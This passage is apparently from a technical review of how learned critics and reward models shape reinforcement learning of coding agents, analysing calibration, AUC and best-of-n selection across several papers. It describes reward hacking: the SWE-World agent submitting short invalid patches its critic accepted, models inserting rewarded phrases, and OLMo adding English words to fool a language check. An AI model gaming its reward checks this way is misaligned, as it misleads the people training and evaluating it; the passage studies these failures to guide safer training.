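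Shum and colleagues also plotted the scores of 32 attempts at each of eight randomly chosen tasks. A gave high scores to the attempts that had resolved the issue and low scores to the rest. B often did the reverse, and its scores for resolved and unresolved attempts overlapped. The paper's summary of the plots mistakenly attributes the misleading signals to "Model A", but the plots and the surrounding text show that they came from B.

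### Several differences in the training data

Shum and colleagues trained both critics on 20,000 trajectories but chose the trajectories differently. In a later experiment, they used a third critic, different from both, which they call poorly calibrated.

| | Critic A | Critic B | Poorly calibrated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training trajectories | 20,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Successes to failures | 2 : 1 | 1 : 4 | 1 : 2 |
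| Agents that produced them | Mixed | Off-policy only | Off-policy only |
| Task collections | Several | SWE-rebench | SWE-rebench |
| Context length | 256k tokens | 256k tokens | 256k tokens |

Elsewhere in the paper, "off-policy" means trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4, and "mixed" means those plus some from Qwen's own coding models. A and B therefore differ in three ways, and the experiment doesn't isolate which difference made training on B fail.

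Other experiments in the paper change one factor at a time. On trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, the larger of two Qwen agents used for evaluation, moving from a 2:1 to a 1:4 ratio lowered AUC only from 0.755 to 0.742. Using SWE-rebench alone gave a slightly higher AUC than combining three collections (0.774 against 0.766). Mixing agents raised AUC by about 0.02. Together, these effects add up to about 0.03, a third of the gap between A and B. The factors may reinforce one another. Chance may also have played a part, since A and B were early, small-scale critics and the paper reports only one of each.

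The calibration gap is easier to explain. A critic learns how common success is in its training data as well as what success looks like. Changing the ratio of successes to failures from 2:1 to 1:4 makes the odds of success eight times lower, and an ideal critic would divide all its odds by eight. A trajectory that scored 0.80 (odds of 4 to 1) would now score 0.33 (1 to 2), but the ranking would stay the same. The results of the ratio experiment roughly match this pattern. ECE rose from 0.121 to 0.299, AUC barely changed, and the resolve rate when selecting from 32 attempts went from 71.0% to 71.8%. B's high proportion of failures could therefore account for much of its calibration error without making it worse at telling good patches from bad.

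### How selection can hide a bad training signal

Best-of-n uses one attempt from each group and discards the others, while group-relative training uses all of them. Here are two invented critics scoring the same four attempts:

| Attempt | Critic 1 score | Critic 1 advantage | Critic 2 score | Critic 2 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | +1.15 | 0.90 | +1.31 |
| Correct | 0.80 | +0.82 | 0.10 | −1.49 |
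| Wrong | 0.30 | −0.82 | 0.60 | +0.26 |
| Wrong | 0.20 | −1.15 | 0.50 | −0.09 |

Both critics select the same correct patch. Critic 1 reinforces both correct attempts and discourages both wrong ones. Critic 2 strongly discourages one correct attempt and slightly reinforces a wrong one, and its advantages for the two correct attempts sum to less than zero. If the discouraged correct patch took an unusual but valid approach, the agent would learn to avoid that approach.

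Work on chat models has also found that the properties that make a reward model good for selection differ from those that make it good for training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, but that training on it can be arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter chat model, using a larger reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. Training on a reward with a perfect ranking but compressed scores improved true quality more slowly than training on learned rewards that correctly ordered at most 66% of the policy's own answer pairs.

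That experiment used a training method that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, which would undo an even compression of the scores, so slow learning of this kind is a less likely explanation for critic B. Razin and colleagues also found that reward models tended to cause reward hacking when they had high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the policy's own, which is closer to B's situation.

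*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated more than 100 chat reward models on a new benchmark. Benchmark scores closely tracked best-of-n performance but were only a rough guide to reinforcement learning results, which could drop sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy. That mismatch probably does not apply to A and B, because Shum and colleagues built their critics mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the same base model as the agent they trained.

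### The argument from the policy gradient

Shum and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why their three measurements matter. The vector ∇log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the policy's weights to make trajectory τ more likely. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each sampled trajectory pulls the weights in its own direction, in proportion to its reward. With the critic's score r as the reward, the expected update is

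$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\bigr]$$

The ideal update would use true correctness c, which is 1 or 0:

$$\nabla J^{\star} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[c(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\bigr]$$

They link each measurement to a way these two updates can differ. When the top-scoring attempt in a group is wrong, it gets the largest weight, and the next round of sampling produces more like it. When the critic scores a wrong attempt above a correct one, that pair pushes the policy toward the wrong attempt. The fraction of correct–wrong pairs where this happens is 1 − AUC, or 24% for A and 33% for B. They infer that a low AUC leads to "unstable or divergent RL behavior". They also argue that a calibrated critic gives the same expected update as true correctness would, while a miscalibrated one adds bias and variance.

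How much damage a top-ranked error does depends on the other scores in its group. If fifteen attempts score 0.80 and a wrong one scores 0.81, group-relative training gives the wrong one an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. If the other scores are well spread out, an equally small lead has little effect on the advantage. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, describes the reverse case, in which one attempt scores slightly below eleven tied ones and gets an advantage of −3.32, no matter how small the difference.

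The claims about calibration and AUC have more serious problems.

### A perfectly calibrated critic that teaches nothing

Suppose an agent resolves 40% of its tasks, and a critic gives every trajectory a score of 0.4. All the scores fall in one bin, where the average score and the success rate are both 0.4, so the ECE is zero. The expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[0.4\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\bigr] = 0.4\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla\log\pi(\tau)\bigr] = 0$$

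The last expectation is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so making some trajectories more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Group-relative training gives the same result, since every score equals the group's mean. Using true correctness as the reward would give a useful update here, so calibration alone does not make the two updates equal.

The derivation fails when it replaces c with its average among trajectories that have the same score. Those trajectories pull the weights in different directions, and the successful ones may pull differently from the failures. For a calibrated critic, the difference between the updates is

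$$\nabla J^{\star} - \nabla J = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}(c,\;\nabla\log\pi \mid r)\bigr]$$

This is zero if, among trajectories with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the pull. In practice, that would mean the critic's score captures everything about success that training could reinforce, which is a much stronger condition than calibration.

A low ECE can also arise this way in real training. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent in a text-based household environment to state its confidence at each step. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, depending on the reward, while the success rate per step was 0.057. Much of the improvement in calibration came from learning that success was rare. AUC in the first steps of an attempt also rose, but only by 0.05 to 0.10.

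Shum and colleagues ask for a good AUC as well as calibration, which would rule out the constant critic because its AUC is 0.5. A slightly more elaborate critic meets both criteria but is just as useless for training.

### An AUC that mostly compares different tasks

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) describes two issues from the web framework Django that the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. A critic that scored every attempt at the easy issue 0.9 and every attempt at the hard one 0.1, without reading any of them, would have an ECE of zero and an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts. But all its scores within each issue would be tied, so every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

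The trouble is that AUC over a whole benchmark pools attempts at different tasks, while group-relative training only ever compares attempts at the same one. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits the pooled figure into its two parts:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same task. With 500 tasks and the same number of attempts at each, λ cannot exceed 1/500. So if AUC is computed as Shum and colleagues describe, at least 99.8% of the comparisons are between attempts at different tasks. A critic could therefore gain much of its AUC by recognizing which tasks are easy.

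The effect is large in practice. On about 80,000 trajectories from a coding agent, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each attempt using only how often the same model's other attempts at that task had failed. These scores reached a pooled AUC of 0.945. They also cite a predictor that uses only fixed properties of a task, before any attempt begins, and reaches 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified. That is higher than critic A's 0.764, although the agents and samples differ.

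Shum and colleagues' results show that pooled AUC is only loosely related to how well a critic ranks attempts at the same task. They evaluated the learned critic from DeepSWE, an open coding agent, on 32 attempts per task by Qwen3-Coder-Max. Its AUC was 0.740, yet selecting with it lowered the resolve rate from 67.0% to 66.2%. Selecting with Critic B, which had an AUC of 0.669, raised the resolve rate by 4.5 points. The DeepSWE critic may have done worse partly because its shorter context of 76,000 tokens leaves some long trajectories without a score.

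Best-of-n is the only one of the three measurements that compares attempts within a task. A critic whose scores reflected only task difficulty would gain nothing from selection, so the scores from both A and B must contain some information about individual attempts. The eight plotted tasks suggest that A separated attempts better. This evidence is more relevant to training than the AUC gap of 0.095, but it covers only eight of the 500 tasks. Shum and colleagues could have computed the within-task AUC from the same data, but do not report it.

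Even within a task, AUC leaves out part of what drives an update. For a group of G attempts with gradients gᵢ = ∇log π(τᵢ), the update before dividing by the standard deviation can be rewritten as a sum over pairs:

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)$$

This supports the idea that misordered pairs push training in the wrong direction. But the sum weights each pair by the gap between its scores, whereas AUC counts a gap of 0.01 the same as a gap of 0.80. The sum also includes pairs in which both attempts are correct or both are wrong, which AUC leaves out. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, 48 pairs match a correct attempt with a wrong one and 72 do not. Those 72 pairs contribute nothing when tests are the reward, but with a critic they teach the agent to produce whatever the critic scores higher among equally correct patches, such as confident comments.

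### Miscalibration that cancels out

Adding the same amount to every score in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. *ViRA* proves that multiplying every score in a group by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, even if the amount or multiplier differs between groups. *SetGRPO* (2026) applied four such transformations to saved groups of responses and found no systematic change in the training coefficients.

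For example, if half the attempts on a benchmark succeed, halving all of a perfectly calibrated critic's scores lowers its average score from 0.50 to 0.25 and raises its ECE from 0 to 0.25, which is worse than critic B's. Training on the halved scores would go exactly as before. Training would also be unchanged if the critic scored attempts too high on every Django issue and too low on every issue from another project, because each shift changes all the scores in a group equally.

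B's training data would tend to cause an error close to this form, though not exactly of it. Dividing the odds by eight turns Critic 1's scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.53, 0.33, 0.05 and 0.03. The advantages change from +1.15, +0.82, −0.82 and −1.15 to +1.41, +0.47, −0.89 and −0.99. The second correct attempt gets less credit, but all the signs stay the same, so the update still favors correct patches. An error of this kind would be unlikely to make a run collapse on its own.

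Calibration matters when a critic's errors differ between attempts at the same task, as when it overrates only patches with confident comments. It also matters when trainers add the critic's score to a test result, because the spread of the critic's scores then determines how much they count relative to the tests.

The claim that miscalibration adds variance fails in a similar case. Write g for the update from a single trajectory, g* for the update it would give if the score were replaced by the true success rate at that score, and δ for the difference g* − g. Then

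$$\operatorname{Var}[g] = \operatorname{Var}[g^{\star}] + \operatorname{Var}[\delta] - 2\operatorname{Cov}(g^{\star},\delta)$$

Shum and colleagues conclude that Var[g] is always at least Var[g*], which would follow if the covariance term could never reduce the total. But for the critic with halved scores, g is half of g*, so its variance is a quarter as large. The lower variance is no real advantage, since the useful part of the update is halved too, but it shows that a high ECE does not by itself make updates noisier.

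### Whether a low AUC makes training diverge

Critic B ordered about 67% of correct–wrong pairs correctly and 33% incorrectly. If updates in the right direction outnumber those in the wrong direction two to one, it is not obvious why training should collapse rather than slow down.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) works this out for a checker that gives only a yes or no and makes errors at fixed rates. TPR is the share of correct attempts that it accepts, and FPR is the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Under GRPO, the probability p of a wrong attempt changes at the rate

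$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2, \qquad J = \mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

where η is a learning rate and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. If J is above zero, the agent improves until it makes no mistakes. If J is below zero, it gets worse until it does nothing right.

For a yes-or-no checker, AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so an AUC of 0.764 corresponds to J = 0.53 and an AUC of 0.669 to J = 0.34. In this model, an agent trained on critic B would improve very roughly two-thirds as fast as one trained on critic A, and both would reach the same final performance. These numbers are only illustrative, because real critics give graded scores and these AUCs are not within-task figures. In the model, a low AUC implies divergence only if it is below 0.5.

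The model assumes that the checker's errors are fresh accidents every time. A learned critic tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of patch. Suppose an agent gets 30% of its attempts at a task right. The critic always accepts 80% of the correct kinds of patch and 46% of the wrong kinds, and always rejects the others, which again gives J = 0.34. If training makes all accepted kinds more common in the same proportion until they are all that remains, the success rate ends at

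$$\frac{0.3\times0.80}{0.3\times0.80+0.7\times0.46}\approx 43\%$$

The agent improves quickly at first and then stops improving, because the critic accepts everything it now writes. The success rate falls only if some wrong kinds of patch score higher than the correct ones, as the well-commented wrong check does, or if training leads the agent to wrong patches that it seldom wrote before and that the critic overrates.

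None of the three measurements would necessarily reveal this. Picking the best of 32 attempts stays close to what the agent already writes, as the KL bound for best-of-n implies. Shum and colleagues measured ECE on trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-Max, a different agent from the one they trained, and apparently did the same for AUC. A critic's accuracy on a fixed set of trajectories is weak evidence of its accuracy on what an agent writes after 80 steps of training on that critic's scores. If B's errors grew as the agent changed, its low AUC may have been an early sign of a weaker critic rather than the cause of the collapse.

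### Four rewards compared

Shum and colleagues then trained the full SWE-RM critic and compared four rewards for the same agent, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token. They first fine-tuned the agent on their own agent trajectories. Training tasks came from two public collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, excluding those that were too easy or too hard. Each update used a batch of 64, with 16 rollouts per task, up to 100 iterations per rollout and a context of 128,000 tokens. They used GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way but limits updates per trajectory instead of per token. The runs used no KL term and lasted about 100 steps, and they measured the resolve rate from one attempt per task.

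On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reward, which combines SWE-RM's score with the test result, reached 54.8%. Tests alone reached 51.8%, improving more slowly at first and plateauing early. SWE-RM alone improved faster than tests at first but ended weaker. Shum and colleagues attribute the weaker result to inaccurate scores, but give no final figure in the text. The fourth reward was the poorly calibrated critic, which they describe as comparable to SWE-RM in selection but with a lower AUC and worse calibration.

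The hybrid's lead of 3 points amounts to 274 solved tasks against 259. With one run for each reward, a gap of this size could be chance: if the two results were independent, its standard error would be about 3.2 points. The hybrid also came first on four other benchmarks, however, which makes chance less likely. These are the resolve rates there, in percent:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
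|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated critic | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The agent trained with SWE-RM alone scored about the same on these benchmarks as the agent trained with tests, and slightly higher on three of the four. The differences are tiny (the Terminal Bench scores are consistent with a set of 80 tasks, where 1.3 points is one task), but the results don't fit well with the explanation that the critic's errors hold the agent back. If the agent had learned to write patches that only look right to SWE-RM, its scores should have suffered on other benchmarks too. SWE-RM is a good critic, and using it alone for about 100 steps seems to have done no obvious damage.

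The agent trained on the poorly calibrated critic solved between 48% and 64% as many tasks as the one trained on SWE-RM alone. The table has no row for the agent before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether this critic made the agent worse or failed to improve it. The critic was also trained on a twentieth as many trajectories as SWE-RM, all off-policy and from one collection, with twice as many failures as successes. Shum and colleagues do not report its AUC or ECE. Like B, it was worse in several ways at once, so its failure supports the general finding that a critic can select well and train badly, but adds little evidence that calibration is the reason.

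### What a diagnosis of overoptimization would need

The published curves for A and B show only the resolve rate, so critic B's failure could be overoptimization or training collapse. "Instability" sounds more like training collapse, but a run can start with one problem and end with the other.

For the four-way comparison, the paper plots the average training reward next to the resolve rate but does not discuss it. The reward comes from the training tasks, while the resolve rate comes from SWE-bench Verified. If the reward kept rising while the resolve rate levelled off, the agent might therefore have been exploiting the critic or learning habits that help only on the training tasks. The hybrid's reward includes a test result, so its level cannot be compared with that of a critic's score alone.

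The training tasks have tests, since the tests-only run depended on them. Running those tests on the rollouts from the critic-only runs, without using the results as a reward, would give both the critic's score and true success for each trajectory, and therefore the within-task AUC at every step. If B's within-task AUC started well above 0.5 and fell below it as the agent changed, that would be strong evidence of overoptimization. If it stayed high while the agent's performance collapsed, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in the optimizer.

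Calibration would be even simpler to test. Adjusting B's scores with a fixed increasing function, fitted on held-out trajectories, would remove most of its calibration error without changing its ranking. If training on the adjusted scores still collapsed, poor calibration was not the cause. Shum and colleagues do not report training on scores adjusted this way.

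## A simulated test runner that the agent learned to fool

Shum and colleagues published the resolve rate for their collapsed run but not the critic's score. In SWE-World, Sun and colleagues plotted the critic's reward during a run that went wrong, but not the resolve rate. They conclude that the agent learned to exploit the critic. If they are right, this is the most direct report of overoptimization in a repository agent.

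### Training without running any code

In SWE-World the agent works on real files, and an ordinary sandbox carries out any command that lists, reads or edits them. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code. When the agent submits its patch, a second model, the critic, writes a report of which tests pass and which fail, followed by a verdict of 1 or 0 that is used as the reward.

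The critic has much more information than an ordinary patch critic such as SWE-RM. Its input includes the code of the required tests, the reference patch (which the agent never sees), and a short analysis of the bug by another model that had read the reference patch. In the `average_latency` example, the critic could compare `if samples is None` with the reference fix and trace the test's empty list through the code. The method therefore needs tasks that come with tests and a known solution, but it doesn't need a repository that runs.

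Sun and colleagues trained the critic on 21,000 examples with real test results, half of which were passes. To teach the critic to reason before giving its verdict, they gave another model the true result and had that model write a derivation as if it did not know the answer. They then filtered out derivations that gave the answer away.

The agent was first fine-tuned on trajectories that the critic had accepted, then trained by reinforcement learning with four attempts at each task. Each attempt's advantage was its reward minus the average reward of the other three. An attempt that ended without a submission received half the reward its patch would otherwise have earned.

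The final evaluation used real tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter agent resolved 52.0% of tasks after fine-tuning and 55.0% after reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter agent went from 25.6% to 30.0%. The gains are 15 and 22 tasks out of 500, and either could be chance, though it is reassuring that both agents improved. Sun and colleagues did not train the same agents with real test results as the reward, so it is unknown how much performance was lost by using simulated verdicts.

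### Two runs with different critics

In the main run, where the critic reasoned before giving its verdict, the reward rose steadily and the number of turns per attempt declined gently. In a comparison run without this reasoning, trajectory length fell sharply after about step 20. Sun and colleagues say the agent had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the critic wrongly accepted.

A separate test compared critics trained with and without reasoning on 4,000 examples each. Accuracy was 0.712 with reasoning and 0.578 without. About 55% of the patches in the main critic evaluation were correct (calculated below). If this test used similar patches, the critic without reasoning did only slightly better than one that accepted every patch, which would have scored about 0.55.

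The critics in the two runs may have differed in their amount of training data as well as in reasoning. The main run's critic was trained on 21,000 examples. The paper's list of final models includes no critic without reasoning, so the comparison run may have used the non-reasoning critic trained on 4,000 examples. If so, some of the difference between the runs could come from the amount of data.

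### The missing resolve rate

For the failed run, the paper plots only the critic's average reward and the number of turns. It doesn't report the resolve rate or how many accepted patches failed real tests. The diagnosis is therefore based on the two curves and the researchers' description of the patches.

Training can collapse even without a learned critic. *SWE-Master* describes a repository agent whose reward came from real tests. Early in training, the agent sometimes kept writing and revising its own tests until its budget ran out. About 20% of trajectories ended this way and received no reward, the average reward fell, and training eventually collapsed. These attempts were too long, whereas those in SWE-World were too short, so the collapse in SWE-World probably had a different cause.

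The rule about submissions could also have shortened the trajectories. Suppose a critic accepts 60% of patches whatever they contain. An attempt that ends with a submission earns 0.6 on average, and one that runs out of turns earns 0.3. The agent learns to finish in time, which is easier if it investigates less, and nothing in the reward discourages worse patches. The critic is useless in this case, but the agent has not found a specific weakness in it. This would explain some shortening, though probably not a drastic collapse, because the incentive to finish sooner disappears once every attempt ends with a submission.

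Sun and colleagues' explanation remains the most plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, an experiment with a yes-or-no judge of mathematics answers in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted.

Running real tests on patches from before and after step 20 could settle the matter. This is possible because the reinforcement learning tasks came from three public collections that have working containers. The training log cannot replace this check because, as Moya and colleagues showed, it looks the same whether or not the accepted responses are correct.

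### How many wrong patches the better critic accepts

Even the critic from the successful run made many mistakes. On held-out trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter version had accuracy of 0.754, precision of 0.779 (the share of accepted patches that were correct) and recall of 0.770 (the share of correct patches that it accepted). Sun and colleagues do not report its false positive rate (the share of wrong patches that it accepted), but it can be calculated from these three numbers.

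Let π be the share of patches in the test set that were correct. The critic wrongly rejected 0.230π of all patches. It correctly accepted 0.770π, so a precision of 0.779 means that it wrongly accepted

$$0.770\,\pi\left(\frac{1}{0.779}-1\right)\approx 0.218\,\pi$$

The two kinds of error must add up to 1 − 0.754 = 0.246, which gives π ≈ 0.55. Therefore, about 45% of all patches were wrong, and about 12% were wrong but accepted, which gives a false positive rate of about 12/45, or 27%.

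The same calculation works for the other critics that Sun and colleagues tested, including two general-purpose models given instructions but no special training. The last column gives the precision each critic would have if only 10% of attempts were correct.

| Critic | Accuracy | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Precision at 10% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1, instructions only | 0.740 | 89% | 44% | 18% |
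| GLM-4.7, instructions only | 0.768 | 84% | 31% | 23% |
| Trained critic, 32B | 0.754 | 77% | 27% | 24% |
| Trained critic, 72B | 0.770 | 81% | 27% | 25% |

GLM-4.7 is more accurate than the trained 32B critic but accepts more wrong patches. Accuracy counts both wrong patches accepted and correct patches rejected, so it depends on what share of the patches are correct.

Precision falls quickly on harder tasks, even if the critic's error rates stay the same. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are correct. The 32B critic accepts 77 of the correct patches and about 239 of the 900 wrong ones, so only 77 of the 316 accepted patches, or 24%, are correct.

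Wrong patches that the critic accepts do not necessarily ruin training. If the 4-billion-parameter agent had started with the same success rate on its training tasks as on the benchmark, about half of the patches that the critic accepted would have been wrong. Its resolve rate still rose. A correct patch was nearly three times as likely as a wrong one to earn the reward, so the average update still favored correct patches. Both figures assume that the critic's error rates were the same on the training tasks, which nobody measured.

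Accepted errors can, however, become more common as training reinforces them. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, the larger the share of errors among accepted responses, the more each update reinforces them. The effect also depends on whether learning to avoid rejected responses teaches the model to make the kind of error that the checker accepts. For example, an agent that learns to write tidier patches may produce more correct fixes but also more convincing wrong ones.

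### Why average accuracy does not predict exploitation

Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in mathematics in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made the trained model worse and judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it. Those results suggest that the SWE-World critic, at 75.4% accuracy, would make the agent worse, but the agent improved. Accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome of training because it measures only how often the critic errs, and the outcome also depends on whether the agent can learn to cause those errors.

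Random errors give the agent nothing to learn. *Rate or Fate?* tested this on Python programming problems with a 3-billion-parameter model. The researchers ran real tests, then flipped the results at random with chosen probabilities. The model solved 12.8% of validation problems before training. These are the averages of five runs, with J again the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted:

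| J | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training helped whenever J was above zero, even when the reward accepted 70% of wrong solutions. If 55% of the patches used to test the SWE-World critic without reasoning were correct, its accuracy of 0.578 implies a J between about 0.07 and 0.23. If the critic's errors had been random, the agent should have improved slowly. The agent's collapse suggests that the errors depended on something it could change, or that the run failed for another reason.

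*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compared random and systematic checker errors on sums of decimal numbers. When the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, a Qwen model ended at 82.2% correct, close to the 85.6% it reached with a sound checker. When the checker instead accepted every answer within 10% of the true value, the model reached only 69.2%. Within about 50 steps of training with this kind of checker, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to earn the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

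The researchers then made a checker accept any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase, and repeated this with about 60 phrases. The outcome largely depended on how often the model used the phrase before training and on what the paper calls conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the phrase would have received from a sound checker. It is negative if such answers are usually worse than the rest of their group.

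| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" taught the model to repeat its instructions and never answer. "Let me verify" was just as bad a sign, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it as it learned to answer correctly. Phrases associated with good answers became more common and caused a plateau, because the model then earned the reward whether or not its sum was right.

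By this reasoning, a critic that accepts hasty patches is most dangerous when the agent already submits them fairly often and they usually fail. Sun and colleagues don't report how often their agent submitted hasty patches or how often those patches failed. The same flaw may also be harmless when training a different agent. For example, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" did not harm an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because the model never wrote that word during training.

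A checker that makes fewer errors can do more damage. When the researchers kept only the half of the accepted near misses above the true value, or only the half below it, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for the OLMo model. This was probably because the reward now pushed answers consistently in one direction.

### An experiment that logged the truth

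*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the comparison missing from SWE-World, but for a simpler task. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which features of the request mattered, so they scored every attempt with both the flawed reward and the true one.

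One flawed reward checked whether the features in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to list seven or eight features, though in one example only three mattered. The flawed score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score raised it to 0.871.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured how often each reward preferred the worse of two explanations. This flawed reward preferred the worse one 21% of the time. Another reward, which checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision, did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet training on that second reward left the true score at 0.714, compared with 0.667 for the flawed one. Almost every attempt earned full marks under the second reward, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 updates.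 The difference in true scores is not large compared with the uncertainty, but the reward that ranked explanations better clearly gave no protection.

### Systematic errors that the agent did not exploit

Errors that follow a pattern are not always exploitable. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per problem, as the reward, and the other used about a hundred extra tests per problem. The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so their errors are not random.

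The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On held-out problems scored with the extra tests, the models trained on weak tests were only 0.20 points behind (95% upper bound: 0.75 points). Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as flaws in the extra tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

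These errors may have been harmless because each was tied to one problem. A wrong program that happens to pass three tests for one problem does not help with the next one, whereas a confident comment can be added to any patch. A learned critic can make both kinds of error. But the models and programs in this experiment were small, and a repository agent has many more ways to satisfy weak tests.

### False acceptances and false rejections

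When the agent can learn to cause or avoid a checker's errors, false acceptances are clearly worse than false rejections, because training pushes the agent toward false acceptances and away from false rejections. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Neither of the models trained with this checker collapsed. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual, while OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to make errors.

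The evidence on random errors is mixed. In the *Rate or Fate?* experiment, rewards with the same J gave 16.0% with only false rejections and 14.6% with only false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi take this as evidence that false acceptances cost more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, an error rate of 50% gave these accuracies:

| Model | Half of wrong answers accepted | Half of correct answers rejected | No errors |
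|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2% | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| OLMo3-7B | 87.4% | 80.0% | 93.5% |

False acceptances harmed Qwen slightly more than false rejections did, but for OLMo false rejections were much more harmful. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, in which random false rejections did more harm than false acceptances.

The agent's success rate may explain part of the disagreement. In the *Rate or Fate?* model, the speed of learning is proportional to J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For a problem the agent solves 13% of the time, the standard deviation is about 0.19 with the experiment's false rejections and 0.44 with its false acceptances. The agent should learn about 2.3 times as fast with false rejections, because the few accepted attempts are correct and stand out from their group. The two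 speeds are equal at a success rate of 50%, and above that the agent should learn faster with false acceptances.

*Rate or Fate?* instead presents its result as support for a prediction about the end of training, when almost all attempts succeed. But the prediction is that learning is faster without false rejections, and the experiment found the opposite. The early-training calculation fits better, since the models never solved more than about a fifth of the validation problems. That calculation also suggests that false acceptances matter most for a coding agent on hard issues, where few attempts succeed.

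False acceptances also limit what selection can achieve. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that if a yes-or-no critic accepts every correct answer and a share α of wrong ones, then best-of-n selection with unlimited samples picks a correct answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,\alpha}$$

where p is the share of attempts that are correct. With p = 0.1 and α = 0.27, the limit is about 29%, and more samples cannot raise it. False rejections on their own only mean that more samples are needed. When both kinds of error occur, false rejections lower the limit too, because they remove correct answers from the accepted set. This is why the SWE-World critic, which also rejects 23% of correct patches, would reach only 24%.

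The agent also cannot always avoid a false rejection by writing its patch differently. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* notes that if a checker rejects every answer in some domain, training on that domain teaches the model nothing. Similarly, if a critic misread one project's tests and rejected every patch to that project, the agent would learn nothing from training on it.

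## Three reward models compared on programming problems

True success is much faster to measure when the task is to write a single program. A contest-style problem specifies the input and output, the model writes one Python file, and a sandbox runs it on stored tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (*CodeScaler*, 2026) ran about 30,000 such checks in under nine minutes in one of their timing experiments. They used problems of this kind to compare tests with three learned reward models: SkyworkRM, a general-purpose model; AceCodeRM, which other researchers had trained for code; and their own model, CodeScaler.

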